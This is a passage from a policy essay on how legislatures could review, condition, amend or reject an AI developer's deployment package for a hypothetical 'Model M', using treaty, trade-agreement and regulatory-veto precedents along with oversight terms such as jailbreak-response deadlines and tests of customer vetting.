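The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, which quotes the inquiry, QinetiQ shared responsibility for the failure. Formal independence is therefore not much of a guarantee, and a committee should also ask how much an adviser can see and who pays for the work.

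Private auditors can see a lot if the developer gives them access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also worry that companies might shop around for a lenient auditor, and they want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have experience of auditing but also an interest in more of it. A committee could reduce auditors' conflicts of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer.

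Government institutes such as CAISI don't depend on the developer for income, but they answer to the executive. For that reason, O'Keefe thinks Congress should not rely on them, though his concern is AI that the executive itself wants to use. Ministers can also change what an institute does. Seth and Sankarapu point out that in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute. They see such changes as narrowing the institutes' remit.

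A committee could also pay a separate team to write a counter-case, which would make the strongest argument that Model M is unsafe. This directly addresses Leveson's objection and lets members compare opposing experts. Clymer and colleagues similarly proposed reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and because Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point rules out a counter-case written by a different team. A larger difficulty is that people paid to find faults will always report some, so members would need help telling fatal flaws from minor ones.

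Staff who work for the legislature could give that help. The US Congress once had such staff at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. The office studied the likely effects of new technologies. Staff checking one company's claims before a vote would have less time and handle much more confidential material.

The research office that O'Keefe wants for Congress would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, as congressional committees do, and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be strongly protected. Staff could run some tests themselves, but they would rely heavily on tests run by others and would need to judge whether those were sound. Members could also try out systems in a secure setting.

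O'Keefe expects each party to trust its own staff, and he hopes the arrangement would keep a core of experts in place when control of Congress changes. But two partisan teams could read the same test in opposite ways and leave members to believe whichever reading they prefer. Congress could limit this risk by giving factual questions, such as how often Model M's filters fail, to the shared staff. Party staff could then advise on whether that failure rate is acceptable, a question on which the parties may legitimately differ.

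On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that suggests creating an "AI observatory" to support its committees. The Brussels Times reports that this would be a budget-neutral administrative unit. It would evaluate AI laws already in force and study how AI affects democratic processes. The resolution is not binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*.

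Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, had argued for an observatory in April. *Вигенин*, an article for the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, quotes his complaint that the Commission's AI Office has 140 staff but is not under Parliament's direct control. An observatory would give Parliament its own advisers, but without new money it could hardly hire enough specialists to examine a package like Model M's, and the resolution does not call for it to do so.

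### Confidential evidence

The committee's advisers will need to see material that the developer can't safely publish, such as working jailbreaks, details of biological tests and trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report, and could give the full version to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. A legislature could add its committee to those who receive the full version.

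Seth and Sankarapu propose that outsiders check a developer's results by repeating its tests in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the model's weights hidden. The outsiders would publish the outcome whether or not the test succeeded. Current enclaves can handle some tests on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but they can't securely run models with more than about 400 billion parameters without prohibitive cost. A frontier model like Model M might well be too large.

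The legislature also needs to protect the material it receives. O'Keefe's research office would have staff with security clearances and secure computers for classified proposals. The committee would also need a rule about AI tools, because an aide who pasted the safety case into a public chatbot might be giving it to the developer's competitor. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* reports that the European Parliament is building an internal AI system for sensitive information and drawing up guidelines against uploading confidential documents to public platforms.

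These arrangements help the committee more than the rest of the chamber. In a legislature of 200 with a committee of 15, the other 185 members would vote based on a summary. They could not ask an outside expert about the secret evidence or explain it to their constituents. If they wanted to change Model M's terms, they might not know which safeguards the redacted passages depended on. They would also have to trust that the committee did not favor the release more than they did.

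A good summary would reduce the disadvantage. For each main claim, the committee could state whether it found the evidence convincing, how much of that evidence was secret and whether any members disagreed. Dissenting members could write their own section, and an independent reader with full access could confirm that the summary was fair. The legislature could also let any legislator read the full documents in a secure room, though few would have the time or training to learn much from them.

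Secrecy causes the most trouble when the committee finds a serious flaw that it can't describe in public. The committee can recommend rejection but can't tell the other members why, while the developer can still assure them that Model M is safe.

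## Ways to change a package that cannot be amended

Suppose the committee finds a flaw in Model M's package that it can describe in public. The committee pays testers to pose as small security firms and apply for the version that performs hacking tasks, and the developer approves four of their 20 applications. Most members still want hospitals to have the cyber features, but only with stricter vetting. Under a yes-or-no vote, they can't rewrite the vetting terms themselves.

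A legislature that can't amend a package may still be able to make the developer change it. Legislatures often vote on texts they can't freely amend, such as trade agreements, treaties and ministers' regulations, and they have found several ways to get them changed. Governments draft all these texts, so the procedures are analogies for AI and not existing law on it.

### Changes before the final text arrives

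A US president who negotiates a trade agreement usually needs Congress to pass a bill implementing it. Since 1974, Congress has periodically let presidents submit these bills under a "fast track" procedure, which limits debate time and forbids amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) reports that supporters of the ban argue an amendment could unravel a deal and make other countries less willing to trust American negotiators. *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the ban also keeps the two chambers from passing different versions of a bill, which nothing could force them to reconcile by a deadline. Any legislature with two chambers could have the same problem with a deployment package.

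Congress makes up for the ban by getting involved earlier. It sets objectives for the negotiations, and the president has to consult its committees before, during and after them. The committees in charge, Ways and Means in the House and Finance in the Senate, then usually hold a "mock markup", in which they go through a draft that the president has not yet submitted and vote on amendments, as they would with an ordinary bill.

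The president can ignore the result, but at some risk. Under the most recent fast-track law, which expired in July 2021, both chambers could pass a resolution declaring that the president had consulted them inadequately or neglected the objectives. The bill then lost its protection and members could amend it. Each chamber could also withdraw the protection on its own. The same two committees that advised the president controlled whether these resolutions reached a vote.

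The House has also used its power over its own rules to delay an agreement. In April 2008 President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia against the wishes of House leaders, and the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline for considering it. Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, after the Obama administration had agreed with Colombia on a plan to protect workers and trade unionists.

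Congress has won changes to the text of agreements too. Democrats took control of the House soon after the United States, Mexico and Canada signed a new trade agreement in 2018. They wanted stronger enforcement of labour rights and objected to a clause that gave some expensive medicines ten years' protection from competition. In December 2019 the three governments signed amendments on both points, and the House passed the bill to implement the agreement by 385 to 41. By the end of 2022, Congress had eventually approved every agreement that presidents submitted under fast track, but in this case at least, members voted yes after the drafter had made concessions.

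However, the late changes left members who had not taken part in the talks with little chance to examine the new terms. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not receive the revised text before the bill's introduction, and that the committees held no mock markup on it. Similarly, if Model M's developer replaced its vetting system days before the vote, members would have test results only for the old one.

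The UK has written a stage for comments into law. Some ministerial orders can change Acts of Parliament, and the strictest procedure for examining them is the "super-affirmative" one in Section 18 of the *Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006*. It works as follows:

1. The minister lays a draft order before Parliament. For 60 days, either house can pass a resolution about it, committees can recommend changes, and anyone else can send comments.
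2. The minister must "have regard to" all of these. He can then keep the draft as it is or lay a revised one, with a statement of what he has changed.
3. A committee that still objects can recommend that its house take no further action. The draft then stops there unless the house votes to overrule the committee.
4. Both houses vote on the final draft and can't amend it.

A minister who must have regard to advice has to consider it but need not follow it. If he keeps the draft unchanged, he has to report the outside comments he received, but Section 18 doesn't require him to explain why he rejected a committee's recommendation. A House of Commons standing order partly makes up for this (UK Parliament, 2022). It requires the Commons committee to consider how far the minister took account of its earlier report before it recommends approval or rejection.

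The UK Parliament's *Minister recommended the instrument follow the super-affirmative procedure* explains that the minister proposes the level of scrutiny for a draft order, but the committees can insist on a stricter one. An AI law would need a similar safeguard, because a developer that chose its own procedure would have a reason to avoid the one with the 60-day wait.

In both countries, committees can act against a drafter who ignores them. American committees could help remove a bill's protection from amendments, and British ones can force a minister to win an extra vote. If a committee had no such power, a developer could hold a mock markup on Model M and then submit the original terms.

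### The European Parliament and the SWIFT agreement

The European Parliament must consent to many of the EU's international agreements before they can take full effect. Under the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), a committee recommends approval or rejection, and the whole Parliament then decides in a single vote without amendments. The only amendment committee members can make to a recommendation is to reverse it, so they can't propose approving part of an agreement. The consent procedure is Rule 105 in that edition and Rule 107 in the 2025 edition (European Parliament, 2025).

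Members have more options while the review is still under way. The committee can use an interim report at any time to ask the Parliament to recommend changes to the agreement or to how the EU will carry it out. The HowTheyVote.eu website lists a July 2026 vote on an interim report about a partnership agreement with Mexico. For international agreements, the Parliament can also postpone its decision for up to a year, or ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If it asks the court, the vote is postponed until the court answers.

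The 2023 rules let the Parliament require negotiators to take its recommendations into account before they conclude an agreement, but not dictate the new text. If the negotiators refuse, members can accept the agreement anyway or withhold consent, which prevents the EU from concluding it.

A dispute over banking data shows how much the power to refuse consent matters. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries messages between banks about international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury searched its records for signs of terrorist funding. In September 2009 the European Parliament passed a resolution listing the privacy protections it wanted in a new agreement on this data. EU governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament the right to reject it.

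Members used that right on 11 February 2010 and rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. The agreement had applied provisionally for only ten days. Its rejection left the Treasury with no agreement under which to obtain SWIFT data stored in Europe, which was worse for the United States than for most members of the Parliament. In May the Parliament set out its terms for a replacement, and the European Commission negotiated again. On 8 July members approved a second agreement by 484 to 109, with 12 abstentions.

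The second agreement contained real changes:

- Europol, the EU's police agency, had to check each American request before SWIFT handed over any data.
- Overseers appointed by the EU could monitor searches in Washington and block them.
- The Commission would study a European system for extracting the relevant records, so that the United States would no longer need to receive data in bulk.

The Parliament had asked for stronger protections in 2009, and it got them once it could reject the agreement and had shown that it would. Members had also told the negotiators which changes would win their votes, so the negotiators knew what to revise after the rejection.

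But the new protections worked less well than members had hoped. In 2011 Europol's data-protection supervisors reported that the American requests were too vague for Europol to judge properly, yet Europol had approved all of them. The agreement required requests to be as narrow as possible but did not define how narrow they had to be. In 2013 the Commission decided not to propose the European system.

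Model M's developer could similarly satisfy members by promising that a new department would vet every application to use the hacking version. Members would then know who was responsible for the vetting, but not how many impostors would still get through.

### Striking out, rewriting or separating provisions

Some legislatures can change a text at the vote, even when they had no part in drafting it. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, either house of the federal parliament can strike out a single provision of most regulations. Any member can give notice of a motion to do so within 15 sitting days after the government presents the regulation to that house. If the house has not dealt with the motion within 15 sitting days of the notice, the provision lapses. The minister doesn't have to answer, and can't make the same provision again for six months unless the house agrees.

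The Australian Senate used this power on medicinal cannabis rules in June 2017. The government had excluded the drug from a scheme through which doctors can quickly obtain unapproved medicines for seriously ill patients. Senators struck out the exclusion, so those patients could get cannabis through the scheme.

The rules became looser because the provision that senators removed was a restriction. Members reviewing Model M would need to be careful for the same reason, and they could not fix the developer's vetting of customers by deleting words. If they struck out only the sentence that requires the vetting, anyone who claimed to be a bank could get the hacking version. If they struck out the cyber features altogether, neither impostors nor hospitals would get them.

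New Zealand's House of Representatives can also pass a resolution that amends secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers or agencies make under an Act, or replaces it with new text. Any member can propose this, and the House doesn't need the minister's agreement. It appears never to have used this power, perhaps because a government with a majority can change its own rules when enough members object.

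This procedure would let members write their own vetting terms for Model M. They might require the developer to check each applicant's company registration and speak to a director. But a patient attacker could register a company and hire an actor to pose as its director, and nobody would have tested whether the new checks stopped more impostors than the old ones.

A legislature can also vote on parts of a package separately without changing any of them. The US House did this in April 2024 with aid for Ukraine, Israel and countries in the Indo-Pacific, which the Senate had combined in a single $95 billion bill. Speaker Mike Johnson brought similar measures to the House as four bills. Aid for Ukraine passed by 311 to 112, although more Republicans opposed it than supported it. Aid for Israel passed by 366 to 58, with a different group of members opposed. The House then combined the four bills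 and sent them to the Senate.

Members could use the same method to approve Model M's public release but reject the hacking version until the developer had fixed the vetting. They would not need the developer's consent to split the package, but the developer could decline to release the parts that passed. A split could also defeat the whole package, as in the earlier example of three provisions that could pass only together.

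The parts of a safety case can depend on each other, so someone who understands the case needs to decide where the package can be split. Separating the hacking version from the public one looks reasonable, since the public version has its own safeguards. The committee should check that the two versions don't share a weakness, such as a login system that lets ordinary customers reach both.

### Reservations to treaties

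The US Senate can attach its own terms when it approves a treaty. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, but most conditions need only a simple majority. An amendment would change the treaty's text, while a reservation changes or limits the obligations the United States accepts. The Senate can't impose its terms on the other country. The president passes them on, and the other government can accept them, refuse them or ask for new talks. The president can also decide not to complete the treaty.

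In 1978 the Senate considered two treaties that would transfer the Panama Canal to Panama. To win votes, the treaties' supporters accepted a condition from Senator Dennis DeConcini that gave the United States a right to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. The Senate approved the first treaty by 68 to 32, one vote more than it needed. Panama's government was furious. Senate leaders then drafted a statement, attached to the second treaty, that the United States would not interfere in Panama's internal affairs. Panama accepted both treaties on those terms.

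By contrast, the United States never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, even though most of the senators who voted on it wanted some version of it. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge and his allies attached reservations that limited American commitments to the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson urged his supporters to vote against the treaty in that form, and in March 1920 it fell seven votes short.

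For Model M, a reservation would let members approve the package except for the weak vetting. They might withhold consent to the hacking version until the developer's vetting passes a test. The developer could then fix the vetting, release the rest of the package or walk away, as Wilson did. A reservation works best for a requirement the developer can meet before release. A condition that has to hold for years afterwards also needs someone to enforce it.

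A legislature would have to decide in advance whether a reservation needs the developer's formal acceptance. If it left this undecided, the developer might release the model and later argue that the condition was only advice. The Senate avoids that confusion for many of its treaty conditions by requiring the other country to agree to them before the treaty takes effect.

### Sending the package back

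A drafter learns very little from a rejection alone, and Oregon's school officials often submitted the same budget again after it was rejected. Several procedures are meant to make a no vote more useful.

The European Parliament can object to delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission writes under powers granted by an EU law. An objection needs a majority of all members, not just those present. Under the 2023 rules, the Parliament must give reasons for its objection and may ask the Commission for a new version that takes account of its recommendations. In September 2016 members voted by 602 to 4 to reject rules about the fact sheets that investors receive before buying certain financial products. They thought the sheets' forecasts of returns could mislead people. In March 2017 the Commission issued revised rules that added a forecast for very bad market conditions.

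British ministers issue much of the country's detailed law as statutory instruments, which Parliament can almost never amend. Ministers already withdraw and resubmit instruments often, though mainly to correct mistakes. The Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, found that 35% of the instruments laid before both houses in one week contained errors that ministers had to correct in this way.

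The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) would let members of the Commons ask for substantive changes to an instrument by amending the motion to approve it. The amendment would describe in ordinary language the concerns that the minister had to address. Members would not edit the instrument itself, which the society thinks would raise practical difficulties. If the Commons passed the amended motion, its approval would take effect only once the minister had made the changes.

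The society would give the House of Lords a separate power to put its decision on hold and send the Commons a "think again" message, which MPs would have to debate and answer. It also proposes letting a committee delay an instrument if the minister has left out important information or documents. That would suit safety cases well, because a developer that submitted Model M's package without the evidence for its vetting would face a delay.

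Peers did something similar in October 2015, when the government wanted to cut tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. They voted to delay approval until ministers had responded to an independent analysis of the cuts and proposed help for those who would lose money. A month later the chancellor, George Osborne, dropped the cuts. But the government saw the vote as a challenge to the elected Commons and ordered a review of the Lords' powers. Lord Strathclyde's review (2015) recommended that the Lords should be able to ask the Commons to think again, but that the Commons should have the final say.

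A legislature that lets developers resubmit packages could give its reasons for a rejection, as the European Parliament does, and require the developer to list its changes, as British ministers must when they revise a draft under the super-affirmative procedure. It could also follow Australia and refuse to consider the same terms again for six months. A developer would then have less to gain from resubmitting Model M unchanged and waiting for hospitals to lose patience.

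### Which procedures would fix the vetting

The table shows how, if a law on deployment packages gave members these powers, they could use each procedure to respond to the discovery that four of 20 impostors obtained Model M's hacking version.

| Procedure | What members could do | Likely effect on the vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Mock markup or comments on a draft | Ask for better vetting before the developer submits the package. | Fixes it if the developer agrees and leaves time for new tests. |
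| Interim report | Ask for better vetting during the review and postpone the vote. | Fixes it if the developer expects members to reject the package otherwise. |
| Striking out a provision | Remove the hacking version. | Stops impostors, but hospitals lose the cyber features. |
| Rewriting a provision | Write new checks themselves. | Uncertain until someone tests the new checks. |
| Separate votes | Approve the public release and reject the hacking version. | Leaves it weak, but keeps the hacking version off the market until the developer tries again. |
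| Reservation or conditional approval | Approve the package, but hold back the hacking version until the vetting passes a test. | Fixes it if the developer accepts and the test is sound. |
| Rejection and resubmission | Reject everything and list the changes they want. | May fix it, but delays the public release too. |

Commenting on a draft takes the least work, because the developer can still change its vetting before building the rest of the package around it. But someone has to find the flaw early, and the committee may not be able to run its test until the developer has finished the system. If a flaw appears during the review, the best choice is probably to approve the rest of the package and hold back the hacking version. Hospitals would have to wait, but only for as long as the repair and the new tests took.

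Members who care most about the hacking version might still prefer to hold back the whole package, because the developer has less reason to hurry with a product for a few hospitals once it can earn money from the public release. They could postpone the vote on the whole package for a short time, as the European Parliament can, and separate the hacking version only if the developer makes no progress.

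### Who should write the new terms

Whichever procedure they use, members have to decide how precise their request should be. They could describe the checks they want the developer to make, or state the result the vetting has to achieve and leave the method to the developer. The second approach is usually better for technical flaws.

For Model M, members might require that fewer than 1% of impostors obtain the hacking version. Independent testers would submit 300 false applications, and the vetting would pass only if the developer approved none of them. Vetting that let through 1% or more of impostors would have at most about a 5% chance of passing. The developer could use document checks, visits, hardware keys or any other method that worked.

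The developer knows its own systems, so it is more likely than members to notice when a change to one safeguard weakens another. Having the developer write the changes also keeps the burden of proof on it. If members wrote the checks and an attacker got past them, the developer could reply that it had followed the legislature's instructions. A new safety case, with new evidence, would have to cover the revised vetting before anyone received the hacking version.

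A required result can fail too if members choose it badly. The developer could pass the test by turning away almost every applicant, including small hospitals with poor paperwork. Members would need a second requirement, such as approving at least 95% of genuine hospitals within two weeks. They should also keep the details of the false applications secret until the test is over, so that the developer can't pass by learning to recognise the testers while other false applicants could still fool it easily.

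The legislature should write changes itself when they don't depend on technical evidence. If members think private security firms should not have hacking tools at all, testing the vetting won't resolve their objection, and they shouldn't invite the developer to propose a compromise. The same is true if they want a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. They could make such changes in an ordinary bill, or in the kind of amendable approval bill that O'Keefe proposes for government AI.

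They should also legislate when the same flaw keeps turning up. If three developers in a row submitted packages with weak vetting, Congress or another legislature could set one minimum standard for anyone who supplies hacking tools, rather than send each package back separately. Later packages would have to meet that standard before they reached a vote. This would also stop a developer from winning easier terms because its package arrived when members were busy or its customers were lobbying hard.

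If the developer refuses to fix a technical flaw but members still want the hacking version, they can write the vetting rules into law. The law should, however, delay the hacking version until independent testers have tried to get past the new checks.

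## Conditions, expiry dates and deadlines

Conditional approval is consent that holds only while the developer meets stated requirements. One example is holding back Model M's hacking version until its vetting passes a test. That test happens once, before release, but many of the possible failures would come later, after attackers had found new jailbreaks and the developer had retrained the model several times. Members therefore also need conditions that continue to apply after the vote.

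### Writing a condition that works

A condition needs a measurable requirement, someone other than the developer to measure it, a consequence that takes effect without another vote, and a route of appeal. For example, the safety case for Model M assumes that the developer will block jailbreaks quickly. Members could require the developer to block any jailbreak of the biological filters within seven days of learning about it. A regulator would pay testers to find jailbreaks, report them and time the response. If a jailbreak still worked after seven days, the developer would have to limit biology questions to vetted laboratories until it fixed the problem. The developer could contest the finding at a hearing within ten days.

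If the original approval didn't specify a consequence, the legislature would have to pass a new law while the jailbreak circulated. The appeal protects the developer from a faulty test. It may also make the regulator more willing to act, because officials know someone can correct their mistakes.

A fuller set of terms for Model M might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | What the developer must do | Who checks | What happens otherwise |
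|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Serve no more than 100,000 public accounts and 20 vetted hospitals and banks for the first three months. | The regulator counts customers and pays testers to attack both versions. | Access stays at this level until the test results meet targets set in the approval. |
| Reporting | Report serious incidents within 72 hours. Publish monthly figures on jailbreaks and the time taken to block them. | The regulator's auditor compares the reports with the company's logs. | A late report brings a fine, and a concealed incident brings suspension. |
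| Permitted updates | Make only security repairs, bug fixes and interface changes. Seek approval before adding tools or groups of users, or exceeding a set gain on tests of dangerous abilities. | The regulator repeats those tests on each new version. | The developer goes back to the last approved version. |
| Sunset | Submit a new safety case in time for renewal. | The legislature votes on renewal. | The approval ends after 12 months. |
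| Suspension events | Keep impostors from getting the hacking version, prevent theft of the model files, and block jailbreaks within seven days. | The regulator, using its testers and auditor. | The regulator suspends whatever part of the release the failure affects. |

The safety case should determine how long an approval lasts. Model M's case assumes one year of improvement from better prompting and add-on tools, so an approval longer than a year would extend beyond the period that assumption covers.

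The list of permitted updates follows O'Keefe, who would have Congress expressly allow changes that maintain a system's core functions, improve its interface or strengthen its cybersecurity. It would expressly forbid adapting the system to new, riskier uses, but could expand a deployment as it gained confidence. The regulator can't rely on the description of an update and has to repeat the tests, because even a security repair may involve retraining, which can change abilities that nobody meant to touch.

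O'Keefe suggests that, for particularly risky systems, failure to comply with any required safeguard could void the whole approval. Such a severe penalty may be hard to use. If one report arrived an hour late, voiding the approval would take the hacking version away from every hospital that relied on it, so the regulator would be tempted to overlook the delay. Smaller penalties suit minor breaches like this, and voiding the approval makes more sense when a breach destroys the basis for it, such as hiding a failed test.

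All these terms assume that the developer controls the model after release. Khan points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't observe incidents or suspend copies on other people's computers. A legislature would have to treat the publication of weights as permanent and settle its doubts before it votes.

### INS v. Chadha and the power to revoke

In the US Congress, letting either chamber revoke the approval by its own vote would be unconstitutional, though members might prefer this simpler safeguard.

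Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law let either chamber of Congress overturn such decisions. The House overturned Chadha's suspension and five others without debate or a recorded vote.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had in effect legislated, because its vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Legislation has to pass both chambers and go to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that the Court soon applied the same rule to vetoes by both chambers acting without the president. The Court later struck down a board of members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

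Revoking Model M's approval would change its developer's rights in the same way. Congress would have to pass a law, if necessary over the president's veto.

*Bowsher v. Synar* also affects who can enforce the conditions, because the Court decided that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. O'Keefe's proposed research office would belong to Congress, so it could report that Model M's developer had broken a condition, but an executive agency or a court would probably have to suspend the approval.

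A short pause for review may be lawful. When a losing bidder challenges a federal contract, work generally stops while Congress's auditors review the complaint. Two appeals courts upheld this pause, partly because it is limited and the executive can override it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such a pause.

Congress still writes unconstitutional vetoes into laws. One survey found nearly 1,000 new ones between the Chadha decision and the end of 2013. Agencies sometimes respect them anyway because they depend on congressional committees for money, but an AI developer that sells to the public has less reason to. Courts also tend to strike out the veto and keep the rest of the law. Model M's developer could therefore keep an approval that Congress agreed to only because it expected to be able to revoke it. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating in the law that the approval ends if a court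 strikes out the veto.

Congress has better options than a veto. It can list in the approval itself the events that would suspend it, so that both chambers and the president agree to them in advance. It can also require notice of a planned change followed by a wait of, say, 45 days, which gives members time to pass a law blocking the change.

A sunset restores some of the power that Chadha took away. One chamber can't revoke an approval, but it can let one expire by refusing to renew it, and the president can't prevent that with a veto. With a 12-month sunset, each chamber gets this chance every year. But hospitals may depend on Model M by the time renewal comes up, and fear of losing it could push members to renew on the developer's terms. To reduce that pressure, the law could give existing customers a few months to switch to another system after an approval expires.

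The justices disagreed about whether the House's vote was wrong, and why. Justice Lewis Powell thought the House had decided the rights of specific people without the rules and procedures that bind a court. Congress can pass laws about a single person or company, so the majority's reasoning does not rule out a law approving Model M. But Powell's concern is a good reason to let a regulator handle suspensions, applying a stated test after hearing from the developer.

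Justice Byron White warned in his dissent that Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its power to the executive. Postell (2026), in *Chevron and Chadha*, sees the decision as part of a broader effort to strengthen presidential policymaking at Congress's expense. Unless the Court overturns the ruling, a US law on AI packages has to comply with it. Other countries may not face this limit. Either house of Australia's parliament, for example, can disallow regulations on its own.

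### Approval and disapproval procedures

Congress could avoid voting on most packages by letting each one take effect unless members rejected it by a deadline. Under this disapproval procedure, Model M could be released without a vote, whereas an approval procedure would keep it off the market until Congress voted to approve it.

The president's veto makes the difference between the two procedures larger. If the president supports the release and all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can save it under a disapproval procedure by voting against overriding his veto, while it takes 51 to stop it under an approval procedure.

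The Congressional Research Service expects presidents to sign most approvals, because the measures came from the executive branch. But Model M's package comes from a private company, so a president in a dispute with that company could veto approval of the package, or sign a disapproval that he would have vetoed for a friendlier developer.

Since 1996, the Congressional Review Act has let Congress overturn federal agencies' rules by joint resolution, making it a large-scale test of disapproval. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts more than 109,000 rules up to March 2025 and more than 500 resolutions to overturn them. By December 2025, 42 resolutions had become law, fewer than one for every 2,500 rules (Ballotpedia, 2025). The table combines these figures with the vetoes in Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

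| Years | Resolutions that became law | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 1 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 16 | 1 |
| 2021–2024 | 3 | 11 |
| 2025 | 22 | 0 |

A low rate doesn't prove that the Act has little effect, since agencies may write rules more cautiously to avoid a vote. But the timing of the successes suggests that they depend heavily on who is in power. Wolfensberger found that resolutions succeed when the president's party also controls both chambers. President Biden vetoed all 11 resolutions that Congress passed in 2023 and 2024. If a similar law covered AI, Model M might be most at risk just after a change of president, regardless of its safety case.

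*The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) found that the vast majority of actions overturned that year were environmental. The total for the current Congress was still 22 in mid-April 2026, according to *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Congress has continued to use the Act. On 2 December 2026, Newsroom America reported that the Senate had scheduled a resolution on pollution from ships docked in California.

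Congress has also begun to use the Congressional Review Act against older agency actions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes an April vote by both chambers to lift a mining ban in a Minnesota forest more than three years after the Biden administration had imposed it. Agencies don't normally submit such land orders to Congress, so the 60-day period for introducing a resolution had never started. Members can start it by asking Congress's auditors to find that an old action counts as a rule. Courts may limit this tactic. Goldberg's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had ruled against an attempt to make California's clean-air waivers subject to the Act.

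The same feature could be useful for AI packages. If the period for objections to an update began only when the developer submitted it, a developer that never submitted an update could face a vote on it at any time. But the law would have to define submission clearly. The auditors found that agencies often don't know when Congress has "received" a rule, because the Act doesn't define the word.

The Act also forbids an agency to reissue a rule that is "substantially the same" as one Congress has overturned, unless Congress expressly authorises it. This would be a bad provision to copy, because if members rejected Model M over its vetting, nobody could be sure whether the same model with better vetting was different enough to resubmit. A list of required changes would be clearer for the developer.

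Congress has an even weaker record on arms sales. The president must notify Congress of large sales, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to block them. *Arms Sales* (Kerr, 2024) reports that Congress had never blocked a sale this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* explains that before 1986, a vote of both chambers was supposed to be enough, without the president's signature. An earlier edition counts 274 resolutions of both types since 1974.

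In April 2026, the Senate voted on two more resolutions, to block sales of bulldozers and bombs to Israel. Newsmax's *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026) reports that 40 senators voted to advance the bulldozer resolution and 36 the bomb resolution, compared with 27 and 24 for two similar resolutions the previous July. Supporters hope that even failed votes will put pressure on governments. The administration had also avoided the normal review of some sales by declaring an emergency. An AI law with an emergency exception would need to specify who can declare an emergency and when the exception ends.

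*Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) proposes requiring a joint resolution of approval for arms exports instead. Opponents of a sale would then need a majority in only one chamber to stop it.

In Europe, the difference between binding and non-binding objections matters more. The European Parliament can veto delegated acts, as it did with the rules on investors' fact sheets, but it rarely does. It has objected far more often to authorisations of genetically modified crops, in dozens of resolutions since 2015. These authorisations are implementing acts, which the Parliament cannot block, and the Commission has generally gone ahead with them.

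Representatives of the member states also vote on the crops, but they have often failed to reach the required majority for or against. The European Parliament's *Mechanisms for control by Member States* (2020) records a vote of 429 to 85, with 182 abstentions, to change the rules for such deadlocks. Where health or safety was at stake, the Commission could have authorised a product only after a positive opinion from the states, so a deadlock would have blocked authorisation instead of leaving it possible. This was a negotiating position, not a law. A legislature choosing a procedure for AI also has to decide whether a deadlock blocks approval.

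### Deadlines and approval by default

A weakness of approval procedures is that Congress might support a package but not get round to voting on it, so a developer could lose months even though nobody has found a fault. Deadlines address this, but their effect depends on what happens when somebody misses one.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model "without penalty" if CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware. Khan objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest. A House draft implied about $100 million a year for the agency, and Khan expects scarce experts' pay and classified computing facilities to strain that budget.

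Release by default also gives developers a reason to overload the evaluator. An overload could happen even if no developer hides anything, for example if Model M's developer submits thousands of pages just before a holiday, or if two companies happen to file in the same week.

OpenAI's concern is a fair one, however, because an evaluator with no deadline could block a model simply by never finishing. Khan accepts that there is value in not giving a single government body the power to censor releases, but would replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A legislature could combine that extension with a guaranteed vote:

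1. The regulator confirms within five days that Model M's package is complete, and the clock starts. It stops whenever the developer owes the regulator an answer.
2. The evaluator has 60 days and can take one extension of 30 days, with published reasons.
3. The committee has 15 days to report. If it doesn't, the package goes to the full chamber without a report.
4. The chamber votes within another ten days. If the evaluation is unfinished, members see which tests are missing and vote anyway.

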